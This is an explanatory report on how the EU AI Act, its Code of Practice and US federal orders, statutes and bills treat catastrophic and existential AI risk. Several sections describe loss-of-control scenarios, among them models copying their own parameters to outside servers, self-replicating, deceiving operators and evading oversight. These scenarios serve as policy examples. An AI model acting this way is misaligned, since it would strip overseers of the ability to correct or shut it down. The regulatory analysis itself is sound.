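# Which US and EU AI Laws Address Existential Risk, and Why Most Address Privacy, Misinformation and Other Present Harms

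## What it means for a law to address existential risk

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) set conditions on how companies and public bodies build, sell and use software that writes text, recognises faces, ranks job applicants or acts on a person's behalf. The European Union has one general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, which applies in every member state. The United States has no federal equivalent, and its rules come from older federal statutes, presidential orders and, increasingly, the states. In both places, many of these rules address harms that people already suffer, such as leaked personal data or faked sexual images. Others address disasters that have not happened, in which an AI system helps someone kill a great many people or escapes human control.

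Since 2024 several binding laws have covered catastrophic risk from AI, and other topics rank ahead of privacy in counts of AI laws. These facts cast doubt on the common complaint that lawmakers ignore the danger AI poses to humanity's survival and focus on privacy and misinformation. Both parts of the complaint need testing before anyone tries to explain them. Testing them requires agreed definitions, because lawmakers, philosophers and engineers use the same few words for disasters of very different sizes.

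### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The standard form of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope ranges from a single person to nearly all future generations. Severity ranges from barely noticeable to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are those at the maximum of both.

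Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Bostrom also counts a civilisation that stagnates permanently, one that reaches technological maturity in an irreparably bad form, and one that reaches maturity in a good form but then ruins its prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also argues that a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. Her examples include a pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

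The US Congress used the narrow meaning in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A permanent world dictatorship would instead fall under "global catastrophic risk", the Act's separate term for events serious enough to set back human civilisation at the global scale.

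Permanence is awkward to write into a law. Greaves points out that someone living shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain whether it would last. The number of deaths or the cost of damage is much easier to prove, which may partly explain why US state legislators used numbers.

Those numbers describe catastrophic risk, a risk of mass casualties or very large damage from which humanity could recover. Sources disagree on how large the harm must be. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, put the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for advanced AI by the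 Washington think tank CSIS, found that the recent state laws start at about $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths, which is about 16 million times fewer deaths than Grey and Segerie's threshold.

Suppose someone uses an AI model to help design a pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity. If the survivors rebuild, as Europe did after the Black Death killed about a third of its people, the pandemic is catastrophic but not existential. If they never rebuild, it is existential by Bostrom's definition but not by Congress's. If the pathogen instead killed everyone, the pandemic would be existential by both definitions.

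The difference between a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone matters a great deal to philosophers. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because killing the last 1% also prevents all later generations from existing. The distinction matters less to someone drafting a safety rule, because the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make a less deadly pathogen are largely the same ones that would stop it from helping to make one that could kill everyone. A law can therefore reduce the risk of extinction without mentioning it.

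### Loss of control, systemic risk and present harms

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, for example because it copies itself to outside servers and defeats every attempt to switch it off. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that some experts find outcomes as bad as extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a version in which AI systems gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. It judges that the relevant abilities are growing but remain insufficient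 for a full loss of control.

In legal texts the phrase stretches much further. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing group Apollo Research, collected definitions from laws, bills and research papers and found no consensus. They then plotted twelve scenarios by how much damage each would do and how hard it would be to stop, and divided the results into three degrees:

- deviation, which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain;
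- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

A Senate bill that Stix and colleagues quote defines loss of control to include a system that merely deviates from its designers' rules. The EU's code of practice for AI developers does not clearly require loss of control to be irreversible. A law that mentions loss of control can therefore mean anything from a contained malfunction to human extinction, depending on how it defines the term.

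The term "systemic risk" is also confusing because it has two meanings. In the AI Act, it means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks). Bengio and colleagues use it for the side effects of widespread AI use, such as job losses, and warn readers about the difference. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, systemic risks under the Act include risks to fundamental rights and safety as well as loss of control over a model. One such risk would be that a model lets one group manipulate public opinion on a huge scale. The EU term therefore covers many risks that could not be existential, along with some that could.

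Present harms are harms AI already causes. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent, and call their occurrence well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. Grey and Segerie point to the AI Incident Database, a public record of more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. One well-known incident was a deepfake, meaning a realistic synthetic image, recording or video of a real person, in which Ukraine's president appeared to surrender. That video was also misinformation: false or misleading content, whether or not its maker intends to deceive. (Where the maker does intend it, the word is disinformation.)

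Present harms can build up to catastrophes. A single faked video does limited harm, but Grey and Segerie list the failure of democratic institutions under sustained AI disinformation as a catastrophic risk. A deepfake law addresses an early stage of that process, but calling it a law on existential risk would still be a stretch.

### Four questions to ask of a law

Given all this overlap, a law's title and stated aims are a poor guide to what it covers. Four questions do better:

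1. Does the text name extinction or existential risk?
2. Does it name a route to such an outcome, such as loss of control or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons?
3. Does it impose a binding duty?
4. Can an authority stop a model?

A mention of extinction in the recitals of an EU law would carry some weight, but less than the same mention in an article. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that come before the binding articles and give the legislators' reasons for the law. They do not bind anyone on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles.

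A law that names specific routes to existential catastrophe gives a regulator something to check. Chin breaks each danger into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A developer can test for the hazard years before anyone could observe the consequence. A law that names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifies what to test for, which a law that mentions only extinction does not.

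To address existential risk, a law must place a duty on someone who can act on the danger. This matters more than whether the law names the risk. The 2022 US Act names existential risk outright, and its examples of threats include accidental or intentional ones from emerging technologies. But its duties fall on the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency, who must coordinate an assessment and report to Congress, with a new report every ten years. Those provisions don't require AI developers to do anything or allow officials to halt a model.

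Stopping power is a separate question because an existential catastrophe is irreversible, as Grey and Segerie point out. After an ordinary accident, people can sue, regulators can fine the company and engineers can fix the fault, but none of that is possible after an existential catastrophe. Penalties can still deter a careless developer beforehand, but if deterrence fails, only someone with the power to withdraw or block the model can prevent the harm.

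The four answers cannot simply be added into a score, because some matter more than others. A law that lets a regulator pull a dangerous model from the market does more about existential risk, even if it never mentions extinction, than a law that mentions the risk but only commissions a study.

### The compute threshold

Lawmakers also need to specify which models a law covers. Because they cannot test every model for danger first, most use training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform in building a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP measures the amount of computation, not its speed. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

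The European Commission (2025) explains how to do the count in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For many large language models a simple approximation works:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short chunks of text it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

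Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is well over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP but reaches only about a third of the 10^26 threshold in the main US state laws. To cross the state threshold, a model of the same size would need to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens. The European Commission accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true figure, and an error of that size would still leave this model between the two thresholds.

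Developers can instead calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. With 16,000 chips running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each, the same training would take about 65 days.

The Commission's total for a model's training compute includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer then discards. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. A small model can therefore gain considerable ability from a large one and stay below the threshold.

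Compute thresholds in AI laws are a proxy for danger. The AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have such capabilities, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The state laws generally add a test of company size, which CSIS describes as usually being annual revenue of at least $500 million.

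The two thresholds cover different numbers of models. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimated in May 2026 that three models were above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated. The thresholds could also cover too few models, because they count only training compute, and Bengio and colleagues observe that models increasingly improve through extra computing at the moment of use.

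### Kinds of legal instrument

Two texts with identical wording can differ greatly in whom they bind and how long they last.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What can change or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | European Parliament and Council | Companies, people and governments across the EU, directly | A later EU law, or the EU's court |
| US federal statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Whomever the text names, nationwide | A later statute, an expiry date or a court |
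| US executive order | The president alone | Mainly federal agencies | Any later president, at any time, or a court |
| US state law | A state legislature, normally with the governor's signature | Those who live or do business in the state | The state's legislature, a court or preemption |

EU regulations are slow to make and undo, though legislators do revise them. In July 2026, two years after adopting the AI Act, the Parliament and Council amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). Some details can change faster because the Act lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold through a delegated act, a secondary rule that Parliament or Council can block.

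Executive orders are the most fragile of the four. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of very large models to submit reports, but President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. CSIS traces the 10^26 compute threshold in the state laws to that order, so the threshold still applies to developers under state law even though it no longer applies federally.

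State laws are vulnerable to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and set out possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can put pressure on a state, but only the state's legislature, Congress or a court can overturn its law.

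## What EU law says about large-scale AI risk

Only a small part of the AI Act deals with large-scale risk. Six of its 113 articles set rules for general-purpose AI models, and only one of the six, Article 55, sets out what developers of the most capable models must do about dangers to society. Most of the Act's other restrictions address different dangers, which come from particular uses of AI such as screening job applicants or identifying faces in a crowd.

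### Rules for uses and rules for models

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, predicting crimes from someone's personality alone, building face databases by scraping the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or school (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024).

Below the bans come high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management and data quality. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing or border control. (A provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name.)

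Both sets of rules depend on what people use a system for, and the Act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. No company markets a chatbot for making nerve agents, so a chatbot's ability to help make one does not get it banned or classed as high-risk. The entry on the high-risk list most relevant to catastrophe is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

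Chapter V, which was not in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, regulates general-purpose models regardless of their intended use. All providers of these models must document how they built and tested them, publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. Developers who release a model openly, for anyone to download and modify, are exempt from some of the basic duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

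### When a model carries systemic risk

Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the many companies that build products on the model.

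Unlike the US state laws, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It also sets no maximum, so human extinction falls within it as an extreme case of harm to society as a whole. Extinction fits the third feature less well, because that feature better describes a flaw that thousands of products inherit from one model than a terrorist using one chatbot. However, the recitals make clear that the legislators also had weapons in mind.

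Under Article 51, the duties cover models based on their capabilities. The European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the duties apply.

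For models below the threshold, Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider before designating one. The criteria include the model's size, its training data, its level of autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. One criterion mentions models that work with biological sequences, so the Commission could designate a specialised biology model if it is general enough to count as general-purpose. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

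IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition of systemic risk appears circular. A model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and systemic risk is defined as risk specific to models with those capabilities. This circularity helps with regulating dangers that have never occurred, because the Commission doesn't have to prove that a model above the threshold is dangerous before the duties apply. A developer who thinks the model is harmless has to make that case. But the standard for "high-impact" rises as the best models improve. After better models overtake a model that can help with a biological weapon, it can still do so, but only the compute presumption or a Commission decision would keep it within the rules.

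### Recital 110

None of the articles on general-purpose models mentions nerve agents, pathogens or machines that resist their operators. Recital 110 is more specific. The official text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists these among the risks that need attention:

- deliberate misuse, and accidental control problems with models that do not act as people intend;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons;
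- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models.

Several of these are recognised routes to existential catastrophe, and self-replication in particular has little to do with privacy or consumer protection. The same sentence also lists harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. The legislators did not rank the items or separate out those that could kill millions.

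The recital does not mention extinction. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction that affects a whole city, field of activity or community, which is far smaller than a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. This wording suggests a concern with very bad accidents more than with the end of civilisation. But it doesn't limit the law to such accidents, because the recital is not binding and introduces its examples with the words "not limited to".

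The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act give help in developing chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models as examples of systemic risk. Because the Commission enforces these provisions, its view that they cover mass-casualty weapons and uncontrolled AI matters more in practice than the recital's reference to effects on an entire city.

### The four duties in Article 55

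Providers of models with systemic risk must do four things beyond the basic documentation:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do something dangerous.
2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
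4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The fourth duty matters because a thief who copies a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, however carefully the developer installed them.

Article 55 does not require anyone to approve a model before release, whereas a new medicine needs a regulator's permission to go on sale. The developer assesses its own model, and the Commission may or may not check the assessment. The article requires developers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how much remaining risk is acceptable.

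The incident-reporting duty has an uncertain scope. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

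Article 55 applies this definition of an incident to providers of models. The Act distinguishes models from systems, and a model becomes a system only when someone builds it into a product. It is therefore unclear whether a model's misbehavior during a test, before the model is part of any product, legally counts as an incident.

The definition also requires harm. If a model copies its own parameters to an outside server and engineers delete the copy an hour later, without any deaths or power outages, the developer has nothing to report on a strict reading. Yet regulators would learn more about loss of control from this episode than from many of the accidents that do count. A wider reading might stretch "serious harm to property" to cover the copying. A single death is enough to trigger the duty to report, so the provision works better for ordinary accidents than for early warnings of a catastrophe.

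### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is less than a page long, and a developer could reasonably ask what "adequate" cybersecurity or "state-of-the-art" evaluation involves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains this at much greater length. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

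The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine. The first is enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, which the chapter connects with deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The third is cyber offence, meaning help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose. The four do not include bias and privacy, which recital 110 lists alongside weapons and self-replication. The code's list is therefore much closer than the Act's text to the concerns of existential risk researchers.

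A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, its plan for assessing and limiting these risks. For each model it then works through a cycle:

1. Identify the systemic risks the model might pose.
2. Analyse each one, using tests of the model and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, by comparing the results with criteria set in advance.
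4. If it is not, add safeguards or restrict the model, and go through the cycle again.

The developer finishes the cycle before a major decision, such as releasing or substantially updating a model, and sends the AI Office a report on the model. For biological weapons, for example, a company might set a tier at which a model gives a novice substantial help in producing a known pathogen. If tests show that the model has reached that tier, the company must either add safeguards and show that they work or withhold the model.

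The third step is the weak point because each company writes its own acceptance criteria. The code requires the criteria to be measurable and to leave a safety margin, but two companies could choose very different margins for the same danger. As a partial check on overoptimism, the chapter calls for outside evaluators as well as internal ones, unless the model is similar to others already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The *Safety and Security Chapter* also commits signatories to using methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. That standard should rise as methods improve, but it gives little protection where the best available methods are poor.

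The code partly fills the Act's gap on incident reporting. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The code expressly counts a model's unauthorised transfer of its own parameters as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the hypothetical case of a model running on an outside server for an hour would probably qualify.

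By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the code does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators assume it complies with the Act. Article 55 reserves that presumption for companies that follow European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards adopted at the Commission's request. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation whose recital 41 confirms that codes of practice do not grant the presumption. Some accounts therefore overstate the legal effect of signing, including one from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which describes the code as offering the presumption.

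Article 55 binds companies whether or not they sign the code of practice, so it applies to Meta as well as OpenAI. Signatories get an accepted way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a formal alert.

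Article 93 contains the power that matters most for catastrophic risk. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request.

The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For using a banned practice, the maximum is 7% or €35 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore pay up to €3.5 billion for inferring its employees' emotions with AI, and up to €1.5 billion for failing to mitigate the risk that its model helps someone start a pandemic. The Act's maximum fines do not follow the scale of the possible harm,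 although the higher figure partly reflects the difference between breaking an outright ban and doing a required job badly.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers over models or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers replace their leading models often, which reduces the effect of this extra time.

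### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly delayed the rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers and fines for models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
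| Bans on AI systems for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems listed by use, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As a result, the Act's duties on weapons and loss of control are in force, while its main requirements for hiring software are not. Slow standard-setting caused this order, which does not show that lawmakers think systemic risk matters more. When they added a new practice to the Act's list of bans, they chose a present harm, the making of sexual images without consent.

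The Omnibus left the systemic-risk provisions almost unchanged. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it replaced only one paragraph, Article 56(6). The old version let the Commission approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The new version drops that option and leaves the Commission to publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. This removes one way the voluntary code might have gained more legal force. Another remains in Article 56(9), which lets the Commission issue common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate.

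The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over AI *systems* whose provider also built the underlying model, which would include most well-known chatbots. For those systems, the AI Office can now enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties until the company complies. The articles on models contain no such right of entry, so when the AI Office investigates a systemic risk in the underlying model, it must rely on documents, remote access and the threat of a fine.

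### Military use, research and models kept inside a company

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This excludes autonomous weapons, however dangerous, but a model that a company sells to both military and civilian customers is still covered. In AGORA's copy of the Act, the exclusion mentions systems but not models, so it is unclear whether it covers a general-purpose model with only military customers.

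The AI Act also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The second exclusion matters more because every model spends months in that stage and some never reach the market.

There is a good case that the Act doesn't apply to a US company that trains a model far above the compute threshold but lets only its own engineers use it, to write code for the next model. Article 2 covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which means supplying them to others in the course of business. This company hasn't supplied its model to anyone. IAPP adds that the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

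The case that the AI Act covers models a company uses only internally starts from recital 97. As the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Putting into service includes a company's own use in the EU. The recital exempts models used in purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, and the model does not carry systemic risk. The last condition excludes the models at issue here from the exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise extends the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential for serving customers or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

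Which side wins probably depends on where the company does its work. If engineers in Paris use the model every day, the Commission has a strong argument that the company has put it into service in the EU. If the model stays in California and is used only for research, the argument is weak, because a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

For models that a company does plan to release in Europe, the Act's articles give conflicting indications of whether it applies before release. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the two-week notification period can begin before release, but the research exclusion, read literally, removes development from the Act until the model reaches the market. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. This matters because a model could train its successors or copy itself, both of which recital 110 mentions,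 in its developer's own data centre before any customer has used it.

### How the Act answers the four questions

The Act never mentions extinction or existential risk, and it mentions routes to such an outcome, including CBRN weapons, problems of control and self-replication, only in a recital. The code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, describes these routes more fully. The answer to the third question is clearly yes, because Article 55 places a binding duty on developers, who are best able to act on the danger.

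Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to have a model taken off the EU market, a power that the US statute of 2022 gives to no one. This power works best against a company that sells access to a model on its own servers and wants to keep its European customers. If a developer has published the model's parameters, a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. And if a model is already beyond its developer's control in a data centre outside Europe, removing it from the European market will not shut it down.

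## What US federal law and pending bills say about catastrophic AI risk

In 2022, two years before the EU adopted its AI Act, Congress passed a disaster-planning statute that refers to human extinction. In 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to report on their most powerful models, but the order lasted less than 15 months. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires AI developers to assess or limit catastrophic risk. Several detailed bills would impose such a requirement, and some would let the government halt a model.

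### The 2022 Act and Biden's order

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers AI only by implication. Its list of threats in the U.S. Code includes "emerging technologies" but does not name AI. Several other entries are natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. These hazards also seem to have influenced which officials must help with the assessment the Act requires, since the group includes representatives of NASA and the Geological Survey.

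The first report to Congress was due in December 2023. RAND, a research organisation that runs a study centre for the Department of Homeland Security, published the assessment in October 2024 and included AI as one of six threats. *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States* (JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues, 2023) had welcomed the Act as the first time a nation had undertaken a detailed analysis of such risks. But the next report isn't due until 2033, and AI models change too quickly for an interval that might suit a risk like supervolcanoes.

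Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 dealt with AI directly. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, learn from broad data and work in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

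- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The last of these describes loss of control without using the term. A model with added safeguards still met the definition, which was sensible because users often find ways around safeguards.

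The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president make demands of industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections against theft of model parameters, and the results of adversarial tests. Until the department wrote better criteria, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if they were trained mainly on biological sequences.

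These reporting rules did not let officials block a model's release. A company could have reported that its model helped novices make nerve agents, released the model the next day, and still complied with the rules.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. Some accounts credit Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, probably because it is about AI. But that order refers to Biden's as already revoked and directs officials to review what agencies had done under it. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to collect reports under Biden's order every quarter, but it never finished the regulation.

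### The defence authorization acts

Congress passed the 2022 Act as part of a defence authorization act, which sets military policy. Congress passes one every year, so members often attach measures that would have difficulty passing on their own.

The defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that humans carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to form a committee on AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). Both provisions concern the military's own conduct and place no requirements on the companies that build AI models.

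*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties to add export controls on chips to the act for fiscal year 2027. Under one candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, companies could no longer sell their most advanced chips to China or let customers there use such chips remotely, and the ban would have no end date. Such controls affect who can build a frontier model, but they impose no safety duties on American developers.

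### Federal policy in 2026

The White House published its recommendations for a federal AI law in March 2026. It called on Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans in using AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). CSIS counts seven headings in the document, including preemption of state laws. None of the six topics named here concerns mass casualties or loss of control.

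The administration became more worried about frontier models in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered making developers submit such models for government review. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". An executive order in June instead set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to a model before release. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

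On 12 June, CSIS reports, the government did use a compulsory power, issuing an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, for people who are not US citizens. The government can therefore restrict a model without a new AI law, at least when it sees a threat to national security. But export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so the directive would not have prevented a disaster started by an American user or by the model itself.

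In September, Trump and six companies signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title promises more than the document covers. The companies committed themselves to internal controls, audits and board oversight. At a meeting on 3 December, they and the administration set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

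- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models, partly to ensure that they do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The accord is relevant to catastrophic risk because unexpected access to computer systems could be an early sign of loss of control. It is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

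The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new bill that would require government approval before a model's release, and says the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, officials have more influence over releases than the June order suggests. But that influence depends on who is in office, and companies would have no clear rule to follow or challenge in court.

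### What binds developers now

Enacted federal law does best on the least important of the four questions. The 2022 Act mentions extinction, and the 2025 defence act addresses one way it could happen, through nuclear weapons. But no federal statute requires AI developers to look for catastrophic risks in their models or reduce them.

Congress addressed one present harm with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove sexual images, including deepfakes, shared without the subject's consent. The complaint that lawmakers have dealt with deepfakes but not existential risk is therefore close to the truth for the duties federal law places on companies.

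It is less clear whether an authority can stop a model from running. The June directive shows that officials can cut off foreign users. Trump has argued that existing powers are adequate, but none was designed for deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to run, and a company could challenge a broader use of them in court.

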